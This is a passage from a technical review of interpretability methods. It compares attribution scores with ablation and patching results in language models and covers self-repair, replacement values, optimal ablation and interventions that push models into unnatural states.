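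Hanna and Mueller's results show that features can steer a model without being sufficient to reproduce its behaviour. They turned up the features that detect subjects and switched off those that detect objects, or did the reverse, and this flipped Pythia's preferred reading of both kinds of sentence. The effect held on nearly 8,000 further sentences of each kind, and changing random features had no effect. Yet the guitarist circuit that these features came from recovered only a fifth of the model's behaviour. In Gemma, the preference on the guitarist sentences flipped mainly because the probability of the rival continuation fell to a billionth, while that of the promoted continuation rose from 0.000005 to only 0.004. Hanna and Mueller suspect that the model now preferred some other word to both.

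### A keep-only test on the direction itself

Few keep-only tests seem to measure the projection onto a concept direction. The refusal experiment that erased the direction from all but a chosen set of components comes close, but it left the rest of the other components' output in place. Hanna and Mueller applied attribution to a probe that reads a sentence's grammatical structure, and found that in layers 3 and 4 of Pythia, 35 to 45 per cent of their circuit's features were also among the probe's most important ones. This overlap doesn't show whether either set of features could produce the probe's reading.

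*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) keeps only a chosen set of features, but at a single point. It replaces one residual stream vector with the part that those features reconstruct, then lets the later layers run. On average, the answer's probability recovered to 1.05 of its original value (spread 0.09), compared with 0.45 (spread 0.35) for the same number of random features. The random features probably score that high because the baseline replaces the vector with zeros, and the later layers work better with almost any input than with none. Everything before that point also ran normally. If the readout were the projection of the same vector, this test would only add up the kept features' scores.

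A sufficiency test has to let the kept components recompute their outputs from the inputs they receive during the test. For the French module, researchers could find the direction on one set of prompts, rank the heads on another and test on a third. On each French test prompt, they would take every head and MLP before the probe's layer, except the five heads, and replace its output at every token with its average. They would run the model up to the probe, record the projection, and repeat this with larger sets of heads, added in order of rank. They would do the same on English prompts and use the gap between the French and English projections as the readout, because a set that raises the projection on every prompt has not reproduced the concept.

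Three more curves would make the result easier to interpret. The first is the sum of the kept heads' attribution scores, which is what the test would give if those heads still received their normal input. The gap between this curve and the measured one measures how much the set depends on the rest of the model. The second comes from random sets matched for layer and type. For the third, researchers keep the set fixed and add back the early layers step by step, from none up to the layer before the first kept head, each time subtracting what the added layers produce alone. If the score stays near 0 until layer 9 is added, the inputs the heads need are not in place before layer 9, and a description of the module that starts at layer 16 omits part of the mechanism.

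Keeping only the top-ranked components damages the residual stream too much for a fair test of behaviour. Researchers could instead measure the projection onto the concept direction that these components produce, set the projection in an otherwise intact run to that value, and count the French replies. This would show whether the share of the direction that the components can write by themselves is large enough to affect the layers that read it.

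## Why do high attribution scores often fail these tests?

An attribution score describes one normal run of the model. Removal and keep-only tests change the run, so every component after the change receives different input. The score therefore may not account for all of a test's result.

### The terms a score leaves out

Suppose researchers replace the output cₖ of one component with another vector cₖ′ and re-run everything after it. The embedding and the earlier components stay the same. Each later component j receives a different input, so its output changes from cⱼ to some cⱼ′. Write P for the projection onto w at the probe's layer in the normal run, and P′ for the projection after the replacement. Both are sums with one term per component, and the terms that stay the same cancel:

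P − P′ = (w · cₖ − w · cₖ′) + Σⱼ (w · cⱼ − w · cⱼ′)

The left-hand side is the total effect of component k, the bracket is its direct effect, and the sum over all components between k and the probe is its indirect effect. The direct effect equals the attribution score if the replacement suits the type of score. The equation is exact for a probe that reads the raw residual stream, however non-linear the later components are. A score therefore predicts the result of a removal only if the changes in the later components' writes add up to about zero.

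Here are some invented cases where they don't, or where the result misleads anyway:

| What researchers remove | Direct effect | Change in later writes | Total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| A head that a later head can replace | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| A head that a later MLP always writes against | 4 | −2.8 | 1.2 |
| An early MLP whose output many later heads use | 0.5 | 6 | 6.5 |
| One of two heads that give a later MLP the same information | 0 | 0 | 0 |
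| Both of those heads | 0 | 5 | 5 |

Removing either of the two highest-scoring heads has little effect. When one is removed, a later head starts to write along the direction. For the other, a later MLP was already cancelling most of the head's write, and it stops when the head is removed. The net effect is nearly the same in both cases, so removing the head alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

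The early MLP shows the opposite error. Its score is low, so a removal test of the top-ranked components leaves it in place. A keep-only test ablates it, which removes input that other components need, as happened with D in the five-component example. In the last two rows, neither head has a score or an effect by itself, but removing both would reduce a projection from 10 to 5.

An attribution score counts only what a component writes at the token where the probe reads. The component also writes at every earlier token, and later attention heads can carry that information forward. A test that ablates the component at every token includes these indirect routes. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, treated each neuron at each token as a separate unit in Pythia-12B, an open model, and compared its direct effect on the prediction with its total effect. The median ratio of direct to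 total effect was 0, because most units sit at earlier tokens and have no direct route to the output. Among the units with a direct route, the median was 0.77. Direct effects can therefore be a fair guide for neurons at the final token but still miss most of the units in the model.

### Scores and patching effects in reward models

Reward models give the clearest measurement of the gap between attribution scores and test results, because their direction is built in and the gap can't come from errors in fitting a probe. Nadaf ranked the 64 sublayers of each model twice, once by the size of their score and once by how much patching them changed the grade.

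| Quality that the answers differ in | Rank correlation in Skywork (p-value) | Rank correlation in ArmoRM (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 (0.0002) | −0.282 (0.024) |
| Correctness | −0.255 (0.042) | +0.125 (0.325) |
| Safety | −0.067 (0.598) | +0.075 (0.556) |

The averages, −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM, each come from three pairs of answers, one for each quality, rather than the roughly 695 pairs Nadaf used elsewhere in the study. Each p-value is calculated across the 64 sublayers for a single pair, so it doesn't indicate whether another pair would give the same result. Nadaf describes the individual figures as point estimates but considers the general conclusion robust, since none of the six cases showed a strong positive correlation.

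On the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs had the highest scores (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 reward units) but patching effects near zero. The largest patching effects came from the first MLP (30.31), the second MLP (11.53) and the first attention sublayer (6.09), none of which had a notable score. On the correctness pair, attention sublayers in layers 9 to 14 had the largest effects. The last MLP scored high on nearly all pairs, ranking among the ten highest-scoring sublayers for at least 192 of the 200 pairs in every model and quality that Nadaf tabulated.

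Nadaf attributes the pattern to redundancy in the stream, arguing that parallel paths can make up for a late MLP but nothing downstream can recover what an early layer supplied. The claim about early layers fits the identity well, but the claim about late MLPs can't be right for the last one. No component comes after it, so its total effect has to equal its direct effect, apart from the final normalisation. If its score was 5.60 and patching it changed almost nothing, the two measurements must have been based on different comparisons. The score may reflect what the MLP adds to any answer, as with Head A in the film-review example, so that swapping in its output from the rejected answer makes little difference. Or the swap may have put the vector at the wrong token, since two answers rarely have the same length.

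Patching the first MLP moved the grade by 30 reward units, although preferred and rejected helpfulness answers differed by only 6.4 on average. A patch that only carried over the information that makes one answer worse would be unlikely to move the grade that far. The swap replaced the MLP's output at every token with output computed for other words, which probably disrupted the model's processing of the text in general. The early layers are important, but much of their effect may have nothing to do with the preference.

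ArmoRM grades answers on 19 objectives and weights them differently for each prompt, but the library's default direction for it is the plain average of the 19, which may partly explain its near-zero correlations. The study is still good evidence that score and patching effect are different quantities, but because of these limitations it gives little evidence of how badly a carefully matched score would predict the effect of a carefully matched removal.

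### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues' 2022 study of GPT-2 Small had already found backup heads that took over when the main name-copying heads were gone. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, asked how common this is on ordinary text. They ablated individual heads in several families of models by swapping in the head's output from unrelated text, and measured the logit of the correct next word. Their definition is the identity rearranged:

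self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

For example, if a head contributes 0.5 to the correct word's logit and the logit falls by only 0.2 without it, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Their version of the identity has an extra term for the final normalisation, because the readout comes after it. Self-repair is the sum of the changes in the direct effects of later heads and MLPs, plus the effect of the new normalisation.

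Across a million tokens of training text, ablating many later-layer heads in Pythia-1B had a smaller total effect than their direct effects suggested. On average, the model made up for only part of the lost effect, and the amount varied a great deal between tokens. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the direct effect had no clear relation to the loss from ablation. On some tokens the model did better without the head.

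Part of the repair comes from the normalisation. A head's output usually points roughly the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it shortens the stream. The model then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. Suppose the logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and removing the head makes the divisor about 2 per cent smaller. The remaining 9.5 grows to 9.69, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. In Pythia models, each layer's attention and MLP run in parallel, so only the final normalisation follows the last layer's heads, yet some of these heads still showed self-repair. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average in many layers. They present this as a rough figure, and they had to cap the percentages between 0 and 100 to get a usable average. Normalisation doesn't affect the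 readout of a probe that reads the raw stream, but normalisation inside later layers still affects what those layers write.

Another part of self-repair comes from neurons that counteract the head's output. In Rushing and Nanda's example, one component adds x to a logit and a later one responds by adding −0.7x. Zeroing the earlier component removes both contributions, so the logit falls by only 0.3x, and the other 0.7x counts as self-repair. They call this anti-erasure. In Pythia-160M, they ablated a head just before the final MLP and looked at the neuron that repaired most on each token. That neuron usually lowered the correct word's logit in the normal run and lowered it less after the ablation. A few neurons could account for much of the repair. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons per layer, the top neuron compensated for at least 10 per cent of one head's direct effect in over 40 per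 cent of cases. But in Pythia-160M the repairing neurons varied between prompts, and no single one was among the ten strongest on more than 16 per cent of tokens.

Rushing and Nanda are not very worried about what this means for finding circuits. A few components matter far more than the rest, so halving the measured effect of an important head seldom changes its rank. They warn that borderline components may still be wrongly included or excluded. Their argument assumes that repair is partial, but repair can be complete on narrow sets of prompts.

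### Is the model repairing anything?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) dispute the name in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They argue that the later components that appear to compensate were already opposing the ablated one in the normal run, in proportion to its signal. Ablation lowers the signal and therefore the opposition, without any component switching on in response to damage. They test this by reducing the signal in steps.

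The task is to judge statements as true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the stated fact. The readout is the margin by which the model prefers the right verdict. In each of four open models (from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families), Ahmad and colleagues identified a "core" of one or two neurons, which carried 53 to 57 per cent of the total effect on the verdict. Let a be a core neuron's activation on a statement and a′ its activation on the partner. They set the neuron to

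(a + a′)/2 + λ (a − a′)/2

where λ is the dose. At λ = 1 the neuron has its normal value, at 0 it is halfway between the two statements and carries no information about the verdict, and at −1 it has the value that belongs to the other statement.

With the core held at a given dose, they measured the contribution of a later unit r. They replaced r's activation with its value on the partner statement, with the partner's core adjusted to match, and recorded how much the margin fell. Across doses, this contribution roughly followed a straight line:

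E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

A unit with a negative slope γ_r is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay that passes on the core's signal. For example, a counterweight with own = 1 and γ = −3 contributes −2 in the normal run, against the verdict, and +1 at dose 0, when the core's signal is removed. Someone who saw only these two runs would think the unit had responded to the removal by adding 3, though it follows the same rule at every dose.

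The line was fitted at doses 1, 0 and −1, and predicted the results at 0.5 and −0.5 with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. Of the 81 later units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, including 52 counterweights and 16 relays. The size of the slope also correlated with how closely the core's output vector matched the later unit's input weights (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82). The weights are set before the model runs, so this supports the claim that the coupling is permanent. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach on the name-completion task followed the law, all as counterweights.

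The dose account may also explain the noise in earlier results. Suppose a core neuron's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to 0 gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, which overshoots the false value, and +2 on the false one, which strengthens the signal for "false". The same ablation therefore has opposite effects on the two statements, and the doses would differ for another pair.

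The evidence has gaps, several of which Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge. They studied one task at one token. They chose the 81 units because their output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so the share of counterweights among them is not an estimate for units in general. The held-out doses lie between the fitted ones, so they show that the response is smooth but don't rule out other smooth curves. Beyond λ = −1 the response levels off. The law also needed separate intercepts for true and false statements, and failed on Mistral without them. This paper and the 2024 study differ mostly in interpretation, since anti-erasure neurons behave just as counterweights do. Rushing and Nanda themselves suspected that some self-repair is a by-product of giving the model activations that never normally occur.

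The two papers do disagree about normalisation. Ahmad and colleagues found that it explained at most 4.5 per cent of the change they examined, compared with the earlier 30 per cent. Different interventions may account for this, because swapping a neuron's activation between two nearly identical statements should change the length of the stream less than replacing a head's output with output from unrelated text.

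Both accounts imply that a high attribution score can overstate the loss from removing a component, but they differ on whether that loss is predictable. If later components respond in proportion to the signal, researchers can measure the response with a small change and extrapolate to removal. But if a backup head starts writing only when the signal falls below some level, a small change won't reveal that response. The three non-conforming heads in GPT-2 Small are compatible with both accounts.

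### A score that does track knockouts

Some scores from an unmodified run predict the effects of ablation well. In *Every Component Is a Lookup*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2026) score a component by how strongly its output enters the calculations of later components. For each later attention head, they calculate how much the output contributes to the match between the current token and each earlier token. They use the spread of those contributions because attention weights don't change if every match score rises equally. For each later MLP, they multiply the output by the MLP's input weights and take the length of the result. The component's score is the sum of these values over all later heads, or all later MLPs.

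They then subtracted each selected component's output from the input to only the later attention heads or only the later MLPs, and measured how much worse the model predicted 200 held-out texts. In five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, the rank correlation between score and damage within a layer averaged 0.72 to 0.86 for attention and 0.86 to 0.96 for MLPs.

These results seem to contradict Nadaf's, but the two scores cover different parts of the identity. Nadaf's score is the direct effect. The interaction score doesn't depend on the direction w and estimates how much a component disturbs everything after it, which is where the indirect effect comes from. The test suits this score because it cuts exactly the connections that the score measures. The test is also fairly easy, because Chen, Plaat and van Stein selected about five components per layer, spread across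 the range of scores, and these are easier to tell apart than components with neighbouring scores. The test measures damage to general text prediction, so a high score doesn't connect a component with any particular concept.

Chen, Plaat and van Stein also used their framework to trace credit back from a predicted word. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small, it gave high credit to components in the first layer. When the prompts instead contained three different names, which removed the task, the known circuit components in layers 2 to 6 appeared among the strongest inputs 30 to 70 percentage points less often. The frequency of the first-layer components hardly changed, whether or not they belonged to the known circuit. They compare these first-layer components to a constant bias and conclude that a component can contribute a lot without being causally necessary. A difference score for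 a concept direction already applies this kind of control.

### Scores built to predict ablation

What's missing from the interaction score is whether the later components' responses raise or lower the readout. Gradients provide this. The gradient of the projection P with respect to a component's output is a vector g that gives the rate at which P changes when the output changes slightly, with all later components responding. Attribution patching uses it to estimate the total effect:

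estimated effect = (cₖ − cₖ′) · g

For the last component before the probe, g equals w, so the attribution patching estimate equals the ordinary attribution score. For an earlier component, g is w plus a term for how the later components respond to its output. The ordinary attribution score is therefore the estimate that attribution patching would give with the later components frozen.

Activation patching needs a separate run for every component, and a 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all of them with two forward passes and one backward pass. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied it because it takes so little compute, and they recommend it as a filter. Researchers then patch the highest-scoring components directly and discover any that don't matter. Components that the filter wrongly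 scores near zero are a bigger problem, because nobody goes on to test them.

Saturation is one cause of such false negatives. When an attention head puts nearly all its weight on one token, a slight change to its query (the vector that determines where it attends) makes almost no difference, so the gradient is near zero. But replacing the query entirely may still shift the head's attention elsewhere. Kramár and colleagues fix this by calculating the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model, which adds less compute than two forward passes.

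The other cause is cancellation between the direct and indirect effects. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. An 11 per cent error in the indirect effect, which would matter little without cancellation, can then reduce the estimated total to 0.01. Of three neurons whose ranking was among the furthest off, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects. The fix is to repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. When the blocked layer is the one causing the cancellation, the estimate is no longer close to zero, which raises the component's average score.

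With these fixes, the method found the important components with less computation than the alternatives Kramár and colleagues tried, on Pythia models of up to 12 billion parameters. They measured effects on the probability of the next word and used few prompts, so the result may not carry over to a probe's projection. They also judged every estimate against the effect of patching one component at a time. Even a perfect estimate of that effect would be zero for each of two heads that can replace each other.

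Fitting a model to ablation data deals with this better. Researchers ablate many random sets of components, record the readout each time, and look for one weight per component such that

F(S) ≈ b + sum of the weights of the components in S

where b is a constant. Kramár and colleagues include a simple version among their alternatives, which they call subsampling. It estimates a component's effect as the average change in the runs that patch it minus the average change in the runs that don't. Take an OR gate of two heads with a readout of 1. If each run ablates each head with probability one half, the average readout is 1 when a given head is working and 0.5 when it isn't, so each head gets a weight of 0.5. In the five-component example, the same procedure would rank D first.

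The weights depend on how many components each run ablates. In the two-head case, ablating a head matters only when the other is also ablated, so its weight equals the probability of ablating the other. At 3 per cent the weight falls to 0.03, which again barely shows the redundancy. At high rates, each run ablates most of the model, and the weights may describe a broken model. Kramár and colleagues show that the estimate is unbiased if components don't interact. When they do, a single weight per component can only average over the interactions. Unlike a ranking, the fitted weights predict a number for every set of ablated components, and researchers can check these predictions on random sets left out of the fitting. They can also use random subsets to estimate how large an effect attribution patching might have missed.

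### Agreement on a preference for sooner or later

Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, used gradient-based attribution and activation patching to find what makes Qwen3-4B choose a small reward soon or a large one later. On the same prompts, which stated a time horizon, both methods identified attention in layers 21 to 24 and the MLPs in layers 31 and 35. In the patching runs, attention in layer 24 had by far the largest effect.

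Attribution and patching agree on the top-ranked components, which is a looser standard than a correlation over all components. They seem to disagree on at least one sublayer, attention in layer 25. Attribution gave it a strongly negative score for restoring the preference, whereas patching suggested that it could partly restore the preference by itself. On shorter prompts without stated times, attribution was so spread out that the highest-scoring component held less than about 1 per cent of the total. Rios-Sialer and colleagues call attribution alone unreliable for identifying components and use it to choose which layers to examine.

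A score can also miss components that drive behaviour because they come after the layer where the direction is measured. Their linear probes read the preference best at layer 26, with 99.2 per cent accuracy. Two of the four components with the largest patching effects, the MLPs in layers 31 and 35, come after that layer, so no score for the layer 26 direction could include them.

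## How much does the result depend on how a component is removed?

The outcome of a removal test also depends on what the researcher substitutes for the component's output. Later layers still receive some vector in its place, and researchers choose that vector in several ways.

| Method | Replacement for the component's output | Question the researcher can answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros | What happens if the component adds nothing? |
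| Mean ablation | Its average output over a set of prompts | What happens if it no longer distinguishes those prompts? |
| Resample ablation | Its output on another prompt, drawn at random | What happens if it responds to the wrong prompt? |
| Optimal ablation | The constant vector that does the least damage | How well can the model do without information from this component? |

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls these total ablations because the replacement doesn't depend on the prompt. It counts noising as only a partial ablation because the matched prompt shares most of its words with the original, so the replacement can still carry useful information about the original.

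### Zero and mean on a concept direction

In the film-review example, Head A wrote 6 on every review, Head B wrote 4 on favourable reviews only, and the MLP wrote −1 on favourable reviews and −2 on unfavourable ones. The table shows the projection after removing each component in turn, with all other outputs held fixed. Each component's mean is taken over unfavourable reviews.

| Removed | Replacement | Favourable | Unfavourable | Gap |
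|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Head A | Zero | 4 | −1 | 5 |
| Head A | Mean | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Head B | Zero | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Head B | Mean | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| MLP | Zero | 11 | 7 | 4 |
| MLP | Mean | 9 | 5 | 4 |

On favourable reviews, zeroing a component lowers the projection by its raw score, while mean ablation lowers it by its difference score. Head A therefore looks most important under zero ablation and irrelevant under mean ablation, and the MLP's effect changes sign between the two.

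Replacing a component's output with any constant, whether zero or its mean, removes its difference score from the gap, so the choice of constant affects the gap only when later components respond. Suppose a later neuron writes 3 along the direction whenever the projection exceeds 8. The projection in the intact model is then 13 on favourable reviews and 5 on unfavourable ones, a gap of 8. With Head A at zero, the neuron never fires and the gap falls to 5. With Head A at its mean, the gap stays at 8. Head A's output doesn't depend on the reviewer's opinion, but the neuron was trained with Head A's constant 6 in place and doesn't fire without it.

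Replacing a component's output with its mean over concept-absent prompts therefore removes the concept and keeps the constant part, provided the two sets of prompts are otherwise alike. If the unfavourable reviews are shorter, the replacement also overwrites information about length. A mean over general web text would also erase whatever marks the text as a film review, so its effect would be closer to that of zero ablation.

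Resampling can exaggerate the effect of a removal. If researchers replace Head B's output with its output on a review of the opposite kind, the projection is 6 on favourable reviews and 9 on unfavourable ones. The gap falls by 8, twice what Head B contributes, because the head now supplies the wrong signal instead of none. In Ahmad and colleagues' account, this is a dose of −1, not 0.

### The whole output or only the projection

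Researchers can also leave most of the component's output alone and change only the part that lies along the concept direction w:

c′ = c − ((w · c − m) / (w · w)) w

The edited output c′ has a projection of m onto the concept direction. Setting m to 0 erases the direction from the output, as Siu and colleagues did for refusal. If m is instead the component's average projection on prompts without the concept, the edit keeps the constant part of the projection.

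Deleting a component's whole output can damage functions unrelated to the concept. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, tested this on six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, in five models of up to 4 billion parameters. For each task, they set the components that recurred across examples to zero and compared the loss of accuracy with the average loss from ablating the components of the other five tasks. When the components were heads and whole MLP sublayers, ablating a task's own components reduced accuracy by only 0.7 or 5.4 points more than ablating the others, depending on the attribution method. With single neurons, the difference was 29.4 or 26.8 points. The sets of larger components overlapped heavily across tasks, mostly because they contained the same MLP sublayers.

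If a concept's projection falls sharply when researchers zero an MLP sublayer, the reason may be that the whole model depends on that sublayer. A useful control is to ablate the top components for an unrelated concept and check whether the first concept's projection falls as much.

Editing only the projection avoids most of this damage, but it misses what the component passes to others along different directions. Suppose a head writes 4 along w and also writes a vector orthogonal to w, which a later MLP converts into another 3 along w. Deleting the head's whole output lowers the projection onto w by 7, which is its total effect. Removing only what it writes along w lowers the projection by 4, which is its direct effect, assuming no later component reads the removed part. A third run could isolate the indirect route by keeping what the head writes along w and replacing the rest of its output,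 which would lower the projection by 3.

The edit also depends on using the right w for the layer. If the model represents the concept along one direction in layer 5 and another in layer 14, erasing the layer 14 direction from an early head may remove almost none of what later layers use.

### The same circuit under different tests

In 2024, Miller and colleagues measured how much such choices change the score of a circuit that stays the same. They list six choices:

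- the size of the units;
- whether to ablate nodes or edges;
- the replacement value;
- the token positions;
- whether the experiment destroys the signal or restores it;
- whether it acts on the circuit or its complement.

No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed had made the same six choices.

Ablating a node changes a component's output for every later component, while ablating an edge changes it for only one. Wang and colleagues described their name-completion circuit in GPT-2 Small as a set of edges at particular token positions, but it scored 87 per cent in a test that ablated nodes. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges, taking the circuit's token positions into account, the median score was well over the 100 per cent that would match the full model. The circuit therefore fits the model less well when the test follows the circuit's own description. Resampling gave lower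 scores than mean ablation, although the difference was not statistically significant for edges. Ablating at every token position also lowered the scores.

The score also depended on details that a paper might not mention. It rose with the number of prompts used to compute the mean, and it was higher for one ordering of the names than for the other. Even with the method fixed, the scores of the middle half of the prompts spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of per cent.

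Scores for other circuits shifted in different ways. In a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, scores fell sharply when the test left the circuit's heads intact only at the tokens specified in the circuit. Miller and colleagues infer that much of the heads' effect occurs at other tokens. Another circuit, in Pythia-2.8B, recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. Accuracy was about 33 per cent, which is chance, with the whole model mean-ablated, but 0 with resampling, because the replacement prompt always named an athlete from a different sport.

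Miller and colleagues also studied a tiny transformer whose weights researchers had compiled from a known program. At each token, it outputs the proportion of x's so far. One edge carries only the tokens' positions, which are the same in every prompt. Zero ablation destroys this information but resampling preserves it, so the edge belongs to the circuit only under zero ablation. An earlier evaluation had judged search methods that use resampling against the circuit defined by zero ablation, and the methods appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for the search and the reference circuit, and made every method search over edges, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

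They conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology." Zero ablation suits someone who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name at all. Mean ablation over similar sentences suits someone who takes that mechanism for granted and wants to know how the model picks the right name. Mueller and colleagues make the same point about matched prompts. If the matched prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over the random one. For a concept direction, zero ablation helps explain the total projection, and a mean over concept-absent prompts helps explain how the projection differs when the concept is present.

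Later results suggest that the replacement value matters less in some removal tests. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments with mean ablation and got nearly the same results. For heads and MLP sublayers, the accuracy losses from zero and mean ablation had a correlation of 0.97. They define necessity as the extra accuracy lost compared with removing a random set of the same size and types, divided by the model's normal accuracy. For one attribution method, it averaged 0.56 with zeros and 0.59 with means. For single neurons, the correlations between accuracy losses were 0.86 and 0.80. The clearest exceptions were neurons chosen by RelP in the two Llama models, where necessity fell from about 0.48 with zeros to between 0.36 and 0.39 with means. All these tests removed components and measured accuracy. A keep-only test replaces most of the model's outputs, so the replacement value could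 affect the result more.

The choice between ablating nodes and ablating edges still matters in keep-only tests. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for a task in which the model continues a token sequence it has already seen. A strict test keeps only the edges in the circuit. A looser test keeps every outgoing edge of any component with at least one edge in the circuit, and it gave accuracies up to 85 percentage points higher. Keeping a set of top-ranked heads switched on is the looser kind of test, because each head can still influence every later component that is running, so a high score doesn't show that the heads act by writing directly to the probe.

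### Choosing the least harmful constant

Optimal ablation is an attempt to make the replacement value less arbitrary. Li and Janson distinguish two ways in which a replacement can harm the model. Deletion removes information that the component carried about the prompt. Spoofing supplies misleading information, so that the model treats the prompt as a different one or enters a state that never arose in training. Only deletion reflects the component's importance. All total ablations delete the same information, so if one does more damage than another, the extra damage comes from spoofing. Li and Janson therefore choose the constant that does the least damage:

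a* = the vector a that minimises the average of L(output with the component set to a, output of the full model)

where L measures the difference between the two outputs. No total ablation can do less damage on average. Resampling, for example, amounts to drawing a constant at random, and the best constant can't be worse than the average draw. In practice, they start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent.

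On the name-completion task in GPT-2 Small, optimal ablation did 11 per cent as much damage as zero ablation for the median component, 18 per cent as much as resampling and 33 per cent as much as mean ablation. If the reasoning is right, most of the importance that the other methods assign to a typical component is spoofing. The methods also differed in how closely their rankings of components matched one based on matched prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.91 for optimal ablation, 0.83 for both mean ablation and resampling, and 0.59 for zero ablation.

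Optimal ablation also makes small circuits look better. With it, Li and Janson found 1,000-edge circuits for the same task with losses 32 per cent lower than with matched prompts, 62 per cent lower than with means and 88 per cent lower than with resampling. Two hand-built circuits from earlier research also looked closer to the best possible for their size. A search using optimal ablation found circuits of equal size with losses 29 and 42 per cent lower, while searches using the other methods found circuits with fewer edges and losses 70 to 85 per cent lower. Li and Janson take this as support for their method because the hand-built circuits rest on a detailed understanding of the tasks. This support is indirect because it assumes the hand-built circuits are nearly right, and one of them, the name-completion circuit, failed its discoverers' strictest test of completeness.

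With a concept direction, the result depends on the prompts used to fit the constant. If researchers fit it on favourable reviews alone, with the projection as the readout, the best constant for Head B is 4. That is the head's normal output on those reviews, so it appears to contribute nothing. If they fit it on equal numbers of favourable and unfavourable reviews with a squared-error loss, the best constant is 2, the same as the mean. Fitted this way, the constant differs from the mean only when later components respond non-linearly. In a keep-only test, researchers fit constants for all the ablated components at once. These constants carry no information about which prompt the model is reading, but they may push the kept components into an unusual state in which they happen to work well. Testing on prompts not used for fitting guards against overfitting, but it doesn't show that the state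 is natural.

Later work has adopted optimal ablation only in part. Mueller and colleagues include it in their benchmark as a baseline, alongside mean ablation, but their main evaluations replace a component's values with those from matched prompts. They cite the argument that each component then takes only values it would have in some normal run. Li and Subramani describe optimal ablation but use zero and mean ablation.

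### States that the model never reaches

A combination of component values may never occur in a normal run, even if each value does. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with geometry in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. Suppose a model's natural states fill a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both on the circle's edge, gives (1, 1), which lies outside it. Similarly, resampling one head while the others keep their outputs can leave one head's output indicating French and the rest English.

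Damage caused by putting a network in an unnatural state can look like evidence about its mechanism. Grant and colleagues built a three-neuron toy network that takes a state of four numbers as input. It outputs class A if the neurons' activations add up to more than zero.

| State | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | A |
| Class A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | A |
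| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| Class B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |
| First class B state plus the mean difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | A |
| Mean of the class A states: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | B |

Adding the difference of means to the first class B state changes the verdict to A, but only because of the third neuron, which doesn't fire in any natural state. The last row shows that the same network doesn't classify the average of its class A states as A. If researchers used mean ablation to replace a class A state with that average, they would record a complete loss of the verdict and might conclude that the variation within the class was necessary for it.

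The problem also occurs outside toy networks. Grant and colleagues applied three common kinds of intervention to Llama-based models, including adding a difference-of-means vector, and in each case the altered states lay further from the natural states than natural states lay from each other. Edits to the projection alone have the same problem, since they too move the state along one direction without adjusting anything that normally varies with it.

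Such a shift is harmless when the change doesn't affect later layers, or when the claim concerns only their final output. It matters when the change activates a pathway that the model doesn't normally use. An intervention can also look harmless in one context but alter the output in another. In an extension of the toy network, the same altered state gives class A or class C depending on a separate context value, within a range where that value would not naturally produce class C.

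Their remedy applies to methods that learn which part of the state to swap between two runs. Training normally rewards only the right change in behaviour. Grant and colleagues add a penalty for leaving the natural range:

penalty = ½ × (squared distance between h and h_ref) − ½ × (cosine similarity of h and h_ref)

Here h is the altered state and h_ref is the average of natural states with the properties the altered state is meant to have. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama-based model, a small penalty brought the altered states closer to natural ones without making the swaps less accurate. A version of the penalty restricted to the relevant dimensions cut the distance from 0.032 to 0.007 on synthetic data, and the learned swaps then worked better on classes outside the training set.

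Grant and colleagues caution that staying closer to natural states doesn't guarantee that hidden pathways remain inactive, and they have no general way to identify the harmful cases. The reference is also an average, and the toy network shows that a class average can behave unnaturally. The penalty doesn't carry over directly to ablating a chosen head, where nothing is learned except the replacement in optimal ablation. Researchers can still measure the problem by comparing the distance between the ablated residual stream and natural concept-absent states with the usual distance between such states, and by counting the neurons that fire only after the ablation.

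### What a report must state

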